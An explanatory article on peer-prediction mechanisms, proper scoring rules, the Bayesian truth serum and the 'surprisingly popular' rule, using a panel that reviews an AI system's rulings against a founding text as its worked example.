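# Peer prediction and truth elicitation without ground truth

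## Why is it hard to reward a judgment that nobody can check?

Peer prediction is a family of rules for paying people for judgments that nobody can check against a known answer. Each person's payment depends on how her report relates to the reports of others who judged the same thing. Economists and computer scientists have worked on these rules since the early 2000s, usually under the heading "information elicitation without verification". Statisticians have studied how much weight to give such judgments. Their models, such as the standard Dawid-Skene model, use the reports to estimate which answers are right and how often each judge errs.

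Academic peer review is the usual example, because an editor who wants to know whether a manuscript is good has only the referees' opinions to rely on. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, adds drug-trial participants who report their own side effects, experts who advise on a policy that the government then doesn't adopt, and forecasts so distant that nobody involved may live to see the outcome. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) mentions surveys that ask people about their involvement in crime. A newer example is training language models on human feedback, where people rank a model's answers by preference. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, says that this setting, like conference peer review, often has no objective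 truth.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the paper that introduced peer prediction, gives four reasons why there may be no usable outcome to score a judgment against. There may be no objective outcome at all, as with a product's "quality". The facts may exist but be held privately, as with a car's breakdown record. The outcome may arrive too late to motivate anyone. Or it may depend on the reports themselves. For example, an admissions committee member who can in effect veto a candidate can always make the outcome match her negative rating.

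Interpreting a legal text raises at least two of these problems. A higher court may later overrule an interpretation, but its decision is only another interpretation of the same words, and legal philosophers dispute whether every such question has a single right answer. And if the reviewers' objections decide whether a ruling stands, the outcome is not an independent test of those objections.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, observe that checking every worker's output is as much work as doing the whole job oneself. Miller and colleagues add that hiring a second layer of judges to check the first only moves the problem up a level, because the second layer also needs a reason to work hard and be honest. The news site Slashdot did use a second layer, with "meta-moderators" who rated the ratings of ordinary moderators.

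### Flat fees and answer keys

The simplest contract pays a flat fee per report. A reviewer collects the fee whether or not she judges carefully, so if she cares only about money and careful judgment takes even a little effort, she has a reason to skip it, as Lehmann points out. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's example, a worker who screens images for objectionable content can declare every image clean and lose nothing.

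Besides being lazy, raters may want to be nice, fear retaliation or have a conflict of interest, as Miller and colleagues note, and a flat fee does nothing to offset those motives. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) describe the incentive as non-strict, meaning that the reviewer's pay is the same whether or not she tells the truth, so any small outside motive is enough to sway her.

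People often behave better than this model predicts. On eBay, buyers and sellers left feedback on more than half of the transactions in a large 1999 sample, though they gained little from doing so. Lehmann also describes an online experiment in which participants on fixed pay reported more truthfully than participants under a peer-prediction payment. But the experimenters had given each participant the information to report, so honest reporting took no effort. Comparing a ruling closely with a constitution can take an afternoon, and a flat fee seems weaker at motivating that work than at preventing outright lying.

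If the answer will become known later, the payer can do much better with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays for a probability forecast, and the forecaster earns the most on average by stating her real belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less on average. The oldest example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits it as the first attempt at a score that a forecaster could not game by being dishonest. The forecaster states a probability p, and the payer deducts (p − x)² from a fixed sum, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

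Suppose her real belief is q. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot control the second term, which reflects how uncertain she is about the event. The first term is zero only when p = q. If she thinks rain has a 30% chance and says so, she expects to lose 0.21. If she says 50%, she expects to lose 0.25, and if she says 0%, 0.30.

If the penalty were the distance between p and x rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 30% and only 0.30 by saying zero, so she would do best to overstate her confidence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn about intuitively appealing rules that are improper in this way in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The quadratic rule remains in everyday use. For example, *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses it to score their forecasts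 once the relevant prediction markets have settled.

Lehmann argues that when the truth does come out, proper scoring beats any payment based on other people's reports, because honesty is then the best policy whatever the others do. The argument assumes that a forecaster cares only about her average payment, not about risk, and that she understands the incentives. Experiments cast doubt on the second assumption. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a rule designed to work even for people who are averse to risk. They asked participants to report a probability they already knew, and error rates exceeded 40% when the incentives were explained openly. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, whose comparison is summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, likewise found that theoretically sound rules do not always yield better data than simply asking.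 So even when the truth can be checked, a theorem about the best report is weak evidence of what people will actually report.

### A panel without an answer key

Suppose an AI system decides disputes by applying a fixed founding text, such as a constitution or charter. Each decision about what the text requires is a ruling. A panel of reviewers, who may be people or other AI systems, examines each ruling and may flag it as unfaithful to the text. For illustration, assume that 10% of rulings are unfaithful, and that a reviewer who reads carefully finds fault with 80% of the unfaithful rulings and, mistakenly, with 10% of the faithful ones.

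What a reviewer privately concludes from her reading is her signal. What she tells the panel is her report, and the two can differ. For the moment, let every reviewer read carefully and report her signal. How often does she flag? She catches 80% of the unfaithful tenth and wrongly objects to 10% of the rest:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17.

She flags 17% of rulings. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged ruling is unfaithful is 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%, so more than half of her flags are mistakes. The probability that a ruling is unfaithful when she finds no fault is 0.02 / 0.83, or about 2%.

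What should she then expect of a peer who reads the same ruling? If she saw a fault, the ruling is unfaithful with probability 0.47, in which case the peer flags it 80% of the time, and faithful with probability 0.53, in which case the peer flags it 10% of the time:

0.47 × 0.80 + 0.53 × 0.10 = 0.43.

If she saw no fault, the same calculation gives 0.024 × 0.80 + 0.976 × 0.10 ≈ 0.12.

| Signals of the two reviewers | Unfaithful rulings | Faithful rulings | All |
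|---|---|---|---|
| Both see a fault | 64 | 9 | 73 |
| Only the first sees a fault | 16 | 81 | 97 |
| Only the second sees a fault | 16 | 81 | 97 |
| Neither sees a fault | 4 | 729 | 733 |

The first reviewer sees a fault in 170 rulings, and the second agrees on 73 of them (43%). The second also flags 97 (12%) of the 830 rulings that the first passes.

With an answer key, the quadratic rule would reward this reviewer for reading the file as well as for being honest. If she never opened it, her best forecast would be 10% for every ruling, with an expected penalty of 0.09. If she reads it, she can forecast 47% or 2% depending on what she finds, and her average penalty falls to about 0.062. The difference is small, but the payer can increase it because, as Miller and colleagues point out, multiplying all payments by a positive constant leaves the rule proper. If a careful reading takes $5 worth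 of her time, a scale of about $180 per point of penalty is enough to compensate her.

The panel has no answer key, but it does have the gap between 0.43 and 0.12. A reviewer's signal changes what she should expect her peer to report, so a payer can use the peer's report in place of the missing answer. Miller and colleagues call this dependence stochastic relevance, and every method for paying reviewers without an answer key relies on some form of it.

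If the second reviewer's report is unrelated to what the first reviewer saw, it cannot be used to reward her honesty. Suppose the second reviewer flags 17% of rulings at random. The first reviewer then expects a flag with probability 0.17 whatever she saw, so the same report has the highest expected payment whether she found a fault or not. Waggoner and Chen use this situation, with one expert whose colleagues cannot see what she sees, to prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best in every case unless its designer uses knowledge of who knows what. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on economic research with language-model agents, reports that one of its automated methods proposed a scheme for eliciting honest grades. The method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme because each grader's score depended on a quantity that was, by construction, independent of what that grader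 had seen.

Reports can also depend on each other for reasons unrelated to the correct answer. The figure of 0.43 rests on conditional independence, the assumption that once the correct answer is fixed, the reviewers' errors are independent of each other. If both reviewers only check whether a ruling quotes the founding text, their reports will be strongly correlated even though neither has judged its faithfulness. The example also assumes that each ruling really is faithful or unfaithful, even if nobody can observe which. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume such a hidden truth, and note that earlier methods were meant for settings where there may be none. Without one, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% have no meaning, but one reviewer's report could still predict the other's just as well.

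### Shared beliefs and stable behaviour

The reviewer could work out 0.43 and 0.12 only because she knew the three starting figures. Most of the theory also makes the strong assumption of a common prior, meaning that all reviewers start from the same probabilities about rulings and about one another's signals, and each knows that the others do. A more suspicious reviewer, who believed that 30% of rulings were unfaithful, would expect a peer's flag with probability 0.64 after seeing a fault and 0.16 after seeing none, so a payer who had assumed 10% would misjudge her incentives. According to Lehmann, public datasets show that respondents often hold very different priors.

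Once a reviewer's pay depends on what other reviewers report, they are playing a game, and her best report depends on what the others do. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no reviewer gains by changing only her own. In a truthful equilibrium, each reviewer does best by reporting her signal honestly if all the others do so. Flat fees have a truthful equilibrium, but only because they make every combination of strategies an equilibrium. The designer wants honesty to pay strictly more than the alternatives. Even that may not be enough, because the same payment can also support an uninformative equilibrium in which, say, every reviewer approves every ruling without reading it and none gains by being the first to object.

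All of this assumes that reviewers care about their pay and not about the panel's conclusion. Waggoner and Chen include this assumption in their definition of the problem, and Lehmann notes that an adviser who has political beliefs and wants to steer the decision calls for different mechanisms. The assumption looks doubtful for constitutional rulings, because a reviewer may well care more about who wins a case than about her fee.

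### Getting honest reports and working out the truth

Anyone running a panel needs both to give reviewers a reason to read carefully and report honestly (elicitation) and to work out from their reports which rulings are unfaithful (inference). Dasgupta and Ghosh call the two problems orthogonal, and research on them has largely developed separately.

Even honest reports can leave the truth uncertain. If two careful reviewers both flag a ruling, the probability that it is unfaithful is 64/73, or about 88%. If only one flags it, the probability is 16/97, or about 16%, so a ruling they disagree on is probably faithful. These calculations assume that the error rates are known. A real panel would have to estimate them, using the Dawid-Skene model or one of its relatives.

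The calculation is only as reliable as the reports it uses. Suppose the second reviewer has stopped reading and flags 17% of rulings at random, the same rate as a careful colleague. If both reviewers flag a ruling, a payer who still trusts the old error rates will calculate an 88% chance that it is unfaithful. The correct figure is 47%, the same as with the first reviewer's flag alone.

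## How can one reviewer's report be used to score another's?

The simplest way to score one report against another, called output agreement, is to pay both reviewers when their reports match. Its best-known use is the ESP game, which the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004. Two players see the same image, type words that describe it, and score points when they type the same word. According to Waggoner and Chen, the game has produced labels for more than 100 million images. Lehmann explains that the game makes collusion harder by pairing players at random for each image and banning some words.

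Suppose the payer gives each reviewer on the panel $1 whenever her report on a ruling matches a peer's, and all her peers read carefully and report honestly. If she has found a fault, she expects her peer to flag the ruling with probability 0.43, so flagging it earns her 43 cents on average and passing it earns 57 cents. If she has found no fault, passing is better still. She should therefore pass every ruling, and she has no reason to read any of them.

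This happens because unfaithful rulings are rare. With the same error rates, output agreement would have a truthful equilibrium if more than one ruling in seven (but fewer than six in seven) were unfaithful, since a reviewer who saw a fault would then expect her peer to see one too. When only one in ten is unfaithful, she expects her peer to see no fault. So the better the AI interpreter gets, the more reason reviewers have to hide its remaining mistakes. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one.

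### What agreement does elicit

Output agreement works well for labelling images because most players know the answer and expect others to know it. Waggoner and Chen formalised this using common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. They proved that, for questions with a single best answer given one's beliefs, there is a strict equilibrium in which each player gives the best answer based on their common knowledge. Each player leaves out anything that only she knows. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. He adds that, in theory, paying for agreement can elicit at most common knowledge, unless people wrongly assume that most others share their view.

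That is a serious limitation for the panel. The reviewers all know already that most rulings are faithful, but the payer wants what a reviewer finds in a particular ruling, and her peer may have missed it.

Players may not even end up at the answer that common knowledge supports. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give an example with three possible situations, which have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The correct answer is A in the 40% situation and B in the other two. Ann can tell whether the 40% situation holds, but can't distinguish the other two. Bob can tell only whether the 25% situation holds. If it doesn't, he thinks A is slightly more likely (40 to 35) and says A. If Ann learns that the answer is B, she thinks there is a 58% chance that they are in the 35% situation, where Bob will say A, so she says A as well. Ann therefore says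 A in every situation, and Bob's best response is to do the same, although both knew at the outset that B was more likely to be correct. Waggoner and Chen found that this kind of reasoning does lead to the common-knowledge answer when the question asks for an average.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method also compares a reviewer's report with a peer's, but it doesn't pay for a match. The payer treats each report as evidence about what the peer will say, and pays the reviewer according to how good that evidence turns out to be. For the panel, it works as follows:

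1. The payer works out how often a peer flags a ruling when the first reviewer has seen a fault (0.43) and when she has not (0.12).
2. Each reviewer reads the ruling and says only whether she flags it or passes it.
3. The payer picks a peer for her and converts her report into a forecast of the peer's report. A flag becomes a forecast of 0.43 that the peer will flag, and a pass becomes a forecast of 0.12.
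4. The payer scores the forecast against the peer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule.

If the payment is one dollar minus the squared error of the forecast, the possible payments are these:

| Reviewer's report | Forecast that peer flags | Pay if peer flags | Pay if peer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.43 | $0.674 | $0.816 |
| Pass | 0.12 | $0.220 | $0.986 |

A reviewer who has seen a fault in the ruling believes her peer will flag it with probability 0.43. If she flags it, her expected score is 0.43 × 0.674 + 0.57 × 0.816 = 0.755. If she passes it, her expected score is 0.43 × 0.220 + 0.57 × 0.986 = 0.657. If she has seen no fault, she expects 0.897 from passing and 0.799 from flagging. In both cases, reporting truthfully gives her the higher expected score, as long as her peer is also truthful.

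Oddly, the table shows that two reviewers who flag the same ruling earn less ($0.674 each) than a reviewer who flags alone ($0.816). This is because even after one reviewer flags a ruling, the payer forecasts that her peer will probably pass it. Flagging is still worthwhile because a reviewer who passes a ruling that her peer flags gets only $0.220, as the bottom row shows.

With the quadratic rule, a reviewer expects a higher score from whichever forecast is closer to her own belief. The midpoint between 0.12 and 0.43 is about 0.27, so she should flag whenever she thinks her peer is more than 27% likely to flag. Under output agreement the threshold was 50%, and a reviewer who had seen a fault still thought her peer was less likely than that to flag.

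Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium under any strictly proper scoring rule, provided that different signals lead a rater to expect different reports from her peer. Their example uses a logarithmic rule and a product that 65% of raters like. A rater who dislikes it still thinks the next rater is 54% likely to approve, so under output agreement she would pretend to like it. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she isn't. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but she has to trust the payer to do it properly. Miller and colleagues suggest outside audits to earn that trust.

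The incentive to read is weaker than the incentive to be honest after reading. Against honest peers, a reviewer who passes everything without reading it earns 0.856 points on average, and a careful one earns 0.873. To make up for $5 of reading time, the payer has to pay about $300 per point, compared with about $180 when he had an answer key.

He can subtract a fixed sum from every payment to cut the cost without changing anyone's incentives. But if he subtracts enough to leave a careful reviewer with $5 on average, she owes him about $190 each time she passes a ruling that her peer flags, which happens with roughly one ruling in ten. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting deposits in advance. For reviewers who dislike risk, they suggest scoring each report against several peers and paying the average. This makes her payment depend less on which peer she gets, but it doesn't remove the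 uncertainty about the ruling itself.

Bribes and strong opinions can also outweigh the payment. At $300 per point, hiding a fault costs a reviewer about $29 in expected pay, so a $50 bribe would more than cover her loss. The payer can offset any bribe or bias whose size he can guess by raising the rate per point.

### When everyone passes everything

This payment also has an uninformative equilibrium. If every reviewer passes every ruling unread, each earns $0.986 per ruling, and a reviewer who flags one earns only $0.816 for it. If the whole panel reviews honestly, each reviewer earns less, an average of $0.873 per ruling. Everyone flagging every ruling is also an equilibrium, but it pays only $0.674 per ruling.

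Choosing a different scoring rule won't remove the problem. Waggoner and Chen proved that every payment scheme with a finite set of possible reports has an uninformative equilibrium. The proof is short. If the reviewers had no signals and simply chose what to report, they would be playing a finite game, and Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium (perhaps one in which players choose at random). This remains an equilibrium when the reviewers do have signals, because pay depends only on the reports, so a reviewer whose colleagues ignore their signals gains nothing by using her own.

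The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium pays best. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) reports that the truthful equilibrium typically doesn't. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings showed that with two possible reports and a single peer, some unanimous equilibrium always pays more than honesty. They also found a partial remedy for cases with at least four reviewers, where each one's pay depends on all the others' reports. Rewarding a reviewer for agreeing with most but not all of her peers can make unanimous reports pay less than honesty, or stop them from being an equilibrium. Other remedies compare reports across many rulings.

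Miller and colleagues also suggest a simpler defence against collusion, balancing the budget. With three or more reviewers, the payer can charge each one for the score of a colleague whose payment she can't affect. The payments then add up to zero, so the panel as a whole can't earn more by colluding. But passing everything is still an equilibrium, and it pays the same as honesty on average without anyone having to do the reading.

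### What the payer has to know

To fill in the table, the payer needs to know how common unfaithful rulings are and how often careful reviewers err. He also needs the reviewers to hold roughly the same beliefs, though in this example those beliefs can differ a good deal. Suppose a reviewer accepts the error rates and expects her peer to be honest. With the table built for a 10% rate, she does best by reporting honestly as long as she thinks that between about 4% and 60% of rulings are unfaithful. If she thinks only 3% are, then even after seeing a fault she puts the chance of a flag from her peer at 24%. That is below the 27% threshold, so she does not flag the ruling.

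Miller and colleagues propose that the payer estimate these figures from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people reported honestly in the past without the payments, the payments aren't needed, and if they didn't, the true rates can't be estimated from their reports. The objection seems right for a payer who has only old reports. Some later methods avoid the problem by asking reviewers for their own forecasts.

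A reviewer may also know things the payer doesn't. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a mixed grant panel who can tell how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. If the payer asks only for her own view of its quality, she may move her answer towards what she expects them to say. They compare her to a yes-man who tells his boss what the boss already thinks. They suggest asking for separate ratings from the standpoint of each discipline.

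In *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, Zhang and Chen (2014) found exactly when a payer who knows everything about the reviewers' beliefs can elicit truthful reports. If two different signals leave a reviewer with the same beliefs about what her colleagues have seen, no payment rule can make her strictly prefer to report the right one. If different signals always lead to different beliefs, a generalised form of peer prediction has a strict truthful equilibrium. This form scores her forecast of all her colleagues' reports together, which can reveal more than a forecast of any single report. For example, she may have learned that two colleagues will disagree about a ruling without learning which of them will object.

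Zhang and Chen call this a weak requirement that most real situations probably meet. But meeting it guarantees only that honesty pays more, and the difference may be tiny. If the rulings are so hard that careful reviewers catch only 30% of the unfaithful ones instead of 80%, the payer's two forecasts are 0.15 and 0.12. Under the quadratic rule, he would then need a scale of more than $35,000 per point to pay for $5 worth of reading. Other payment tables are cheaper, but they all depend on the same small difference between forecasts.

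### A test with real players

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction payment. The comparison with fixed pay mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. They wanted to test Miller and colleagues' argument that people would naturally settle on the truthful equilibrium, because they can't easily communicate or because they prefer to be honest.

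They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and told them a story in which a group of children visits one of two houses at Halloween, with equal probability. At one house 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, and at the other 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly gets one sweet, and a clown pays the children to tell him which kind they got. They stressed to the players that the clown couldn't check and that any claim was allowed. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of each other's earlier claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average winnings per round.

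In the first version, players in groups of three earned $1.50 for matching a peer on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears, and $0.30 or $0.10 for a mismatch. Honest groups would have averaged $0.91. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's regardless of the sweet rose from 8% to about 46%, and only 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Gao and colleagues had to infer these strategies from the players' claims with a statistical model, but a simpler count gave almost the same results.

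They then tried to make false claims less attractive. When both kinds of match paid $1.50, 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet (55%). In the exit survey, players said they had noticed this and used it to coordinate. Coordinating would be even easier for reviewers, since a careful panel passes 83% of rulings anyway.

Two further versions used groups of four and payments of the kind Jurca and Faltings had designed. In one of them, unanimous claims paid $0.15 and honesty paid $0.50. Few groups settled on a shared false claim, but no game in either version ended with everyone honest. Many players seem to have been unable to work out what to do. In the version that ruled out unanimous equilibria, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random.

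A final group of players got a flat $0.90 per round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15% in the first version. These players also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the payment may not explain the whole difference.

Because honesty took no extra effort in this game, Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may do better where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour, as it does in reviewing rulings. But the effort of reading also makes the uninformative equilibrium more tempting. At $300 per point, a panel that switched from honest reviewing to passing everything would raise each member's pay by about $34 per ruling and save her $5 worth of reading.

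Players stayed in fixed groups, so they had many rounds to learn each other's habits. Gao and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with new partners in every round, which would make it harder for players to settle on an arbitrary signal such as "always M&M's". Changing partners might make less difference on a panel, where passing everything is the obvious choice for a reviewer who hasn't read the ruling.

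## How can forecasts of other people's answers reveal honest ones?

The payer in Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's scheme had to know, before paying anyone, how a reviewer's own finding changes the odds that a peer will object. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method that gets this information from the respondents. His Bayesian truth serum asks each person to answer a multiple-choice question and to forecast how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate forecasts, and also answers that turn out to be more common than people forecast.

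Although a surprising answer could simply be a silly one, the second reward works in theory because people who hold an opinion and people who don't will make different forecasts of how common it is.

### The two scores

Suppose that a share xₖ of respondents give answer k, and that yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. A respondent who gives answer k, and who forecasts a share fⱼ for each possible answer j, scores

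ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ ln(fⱼ / xⱼ).

The first term is the information score. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (Carvalho and Larson, 2011) gives the example of an answer that half of the respondents choose. If the forecasts averaged 25%, the answer is surprisingly common and scores ln 2, or +0.69. If they averaged 75%, it scores −0.41.

The second term is the forecast score, multiplied by a positive weight, α, that the payer chooses. The score is zero if the forecast matches the actual shares exactly and negative otherwise. It is a form of the logarithmic scoring rule, so a respondent maximizes her expected score by reporting her true forecast.

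A respondent expects her own answer to be more common than people forecast on average, because her opinion is some evidence that the opinion is common. People who share it have the same evidence and forecast a high share, while people who don't share it forecast a lower one. She believes the higher figure, but the average includes the lower ones, so she expects the average to be too low. By the same reasoning, she expects people to overestimate how common the answers she rejects are.

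Carvalho and Larson connect this with the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others agree with them. But the argument doesn't require this mistake, because a reviewer who finds a fault in a ruling is right to raise her estimate of how many colleagues will find one.

### A fault that most reviewers miss

The earlier examples assumed that careful reviewers catch 80% of unfaithful rulings. Suppose instead that the fault is subtle, such as quoting the founding text correctly but overlooking an exception three articles later. Careful reviewers catch only 40% of these rulings and mistakenly object to 5% of faithful ones. As before, 10% of rulings are unfaithful, but the panel is now large.

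A reviewer who finds a fault puts the probability that the ruling is unfaithful at 0.04 / 0.085, or 47%. She therefore expects 0.47 × 0.40 + 0.53 × 0.05, or about 21%, of her colleagues to flag it. A reviewer who finds no fault puts that probability at 6.6% and expects about 7% of her colleagues to flag the ruling.

If the ruling is unfaithful, 40% of the panel flag it. On average, the panel forecast that only 13% would do so (0.40 × 21% + 0.60 × 7%), and the geometric mean of their forecasts is slightly lower, at 11%. A flag scores ln(0.40 / 0.112) = +1.27, and a pass scores ln(0.60 / 0.868) = −0.37.

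| | Unfaithful ruling | Faithful ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Share who flag it | 40% | 5% |
| Average forecast of that share | 13% | 8% |
| Information score for flagging | +1.27 | −0.43 |
| Information score for passing | −0.37 | +0.03 |

A reviewer doesn't know which column applies, so she weighs both. If she has found a fault, she earns 0.37 on average by flagging it and loses 0.16 by passing the ruling. If she has found none, she earns 0.01 by passing and loses 0.32 by flagging. Honesty is better in both cases, even though most colleagues will pass the ruling whether or not it is faithful. The payer doesn't need to estimate the base rate or the error rates.

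With α = 1, respondents' scores add up to zero, so the payer spends only the fixed fee he adds. A reviewer who passes everything unread and always forecasts 8.5% flags, the overall average, loses about 0.052 points per ruling. To offset $5 of reading time per ruling, the payer must pay about $96 per point. At that rate, an honest reviewer who reads carefully but misses the fault in an unfaithful ruling loses about $75 on it, counting both scores.

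The truth serum is also better than the original peer-prediction payment at discouraging reviewers from passing everything. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, credit Prelec with showing that, with infinitely many respondents, no other equilibrium pays more in total than honesty. Another equilibrium can pay the same, however. A panel that passes every ruling and forecasts no flags scores zero, and with α = 1 an honest panel also averages zero. Lowering α to one half raises the honest panel's average to about 0.019 points per ruling. Even then, the payer must offer about $270 per point before honest reviewing is worth more to the panel than the $5 of reading time each member would save by colluding.

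Reviewers could also all swap the two labels, flagging what they would have passed and vice versa. If they adjusted their forecasts to match, they would earn exactly what honest reviewers earn. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in some settings, no truthful payment rule that works without knowing the prior can pay honest reviewers strictly more than reviewers who all swap labels.

### What reviewers must have in common

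The payer doesn't need to know the common prior, but the theory still requires one to exist. Reviewers with the same signal must also reach the same conclusions about their colleagues and, as in peer prediction, those with different signals must reach different conclusions.

In the example, honest reporting remains the best strategy when beliefs differ slightly. Suppose a reviewer's colleagues all think that 10% of rulings are unfaithful. She does best by reporting honestly as long as her own figure is between about 3.4% and 31%. If she thinks 35% are unfaithful, she does best by flagging every ruling, including those in which she found no fault. A respondent's answer and forecast together reveal what she believed beforehand, so a payer could check whether respondents' prior beliefs match. According to Lehmann, no study has reported doing so.

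Carvalho and Larson regard the need for a large group as by far the most stringent assumption. Suppose the panel has only five members, all of whom forecast honestly. A single flag makes up 20% of the reports, while most reviewers forecast 7%. A reviewer who flags alone therefore makes her own answer surprisingly common and scores at least +0.79. She can't score more than 0.08 by passing, so she should flag every ruling, whatever she found.

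If the count leaves out her own report and nobody else flags the ruling, the share of flags is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Carvalho and Larson avoid infinite scores by mixing a small constant into all the shares and forecasts, but their method still needs a large group for honesty to be the best strategy.

### Siding with a minority

The same comparison can also be used to decide which answer to accept. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

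On the subtle unfaithful ruling, 60% of reviewers find no fault, so a majority vote would uphold it. But 40% flag it, when reviewers predicted on average that only 13% would, so the surprisingly popular verdict is that the ruling is unfaithful. On a faithful ruling, 5% flag it, which is fewer than the predicted 8%, so the ruling stands. With a large enough panel, the surprisingly popular rule catches every unfaithful ruling of this kind, all of which a majority vote would uphold.

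Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who say no expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore forecast a high share of yes answers, and the actual share is lower than they forecast.

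Prelec and colleagues prove that the payer can't always get the same result by asking people how confident they are, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They give an example of two questions with identical votes and confidence levels. On each, two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence, and the rest say no with 83% confidence. On the first question, people know that about 95% would say yes if yes were correct and 67% if it weren't. On the second, the figures are 67% and 17%. Because two-thirds do say yes, the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. The payer can distinguish the two cases only by using people's forecasts of how others will vote.

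They tested the rule on 490 items with known answers, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where participants had also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference was not statistically significant.

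Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The capitals test asked whether each state's most populous city was its capital. In most states it isn't, so the questions were likely to produce the kind of mistake that the rule corrects. On general knowledge, participants mostly forecast a nearly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

The art test is closest to the panel's problem. Gallery professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and each allowed for this when guessing a price. A vote therefore counted the same shared knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, and a majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

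For the subtle rulings, the rule lowers the threshold much further, to 8.5%. That is risky on a small panel. With 20 reviewers, two flags are enough to condemn a ruling, and about 26% of faithful rulings would get at least two by mistake. Out of 1,000 rulings, the panel would wrongly condemn about 240 of the 900 faithful ones and catch nearly all of the 100 unfaithful ones. A majority vote would miss about 87 unfaithful rulings but condemn almost no faithful ones, so it would make far fewer errors. With 100 reviewers, the surprisingly popular rule would do better than the majority, making about 57 errors compared with about 98. Prelec and colleagues' proof assumes an infinite number of respondents.

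The rule can also fail on a large panel if the evidence is misleading. Suppose 30% of reviewers flag a faithful ruling because its result is unwelcome, when the panel had forecast only 10%. The rule would then wrongly classify the ruling as unfaithful. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule gives the best answer based on the respondents' evidence.

Reviewers who care about the outcome can manipulate the rule through their forecasts. If half the panel forecast that nobody would flag a faithful ruling, the average forecast would fall from 8% to 4%. The 5% who flagged it by mistake would then exceed the forecast and prevail, even though no votes had changed. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents with the truth serum, whose logarithmic forecast score penalizes a forecast of zero extremely heavily if anyone flags the ruling.

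Later tests have been less favourable. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues reproduced the original results but found no significant improvement over majority or confidence-weighted voting in their own study. In three other studies, the rule did little better than simpler methods, though participants in those studies knew barely more than a random guesser. Lehmann also objects that majority voting is a weak benchmark, because forecasting researchers have better ways to combine opinions. Prelec and colleagues also recommend the rule for legal disputes, but none of their tests involved one. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) adapted the rule to combine machine classifiers, training extra models to supply the forecasts.

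### Smaller panels, matching and bets

Witkowski and Parkes found a version of the truth serum that works with as few as three people when there are two possible answers. The payer starts with the second reviewer's forecast of how likely a colleague is to flag the ruling. He raises this forecast if the first reviewer flags the ruling and lowers it if she passes it. He then pays the first reviewer according to how well the adjusted forecast predicts the third reviewer's report. She also receives a separate score for her own forecast.

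Suppose the second reviewer found no fault and forecast 7%. If the first reviewer found a fault, the chance that the third will flag one, given both findings, is about 18%. If she also found none, the chance is about 6.5%. In either case, reporting honestly moves the forecast in the right direction.

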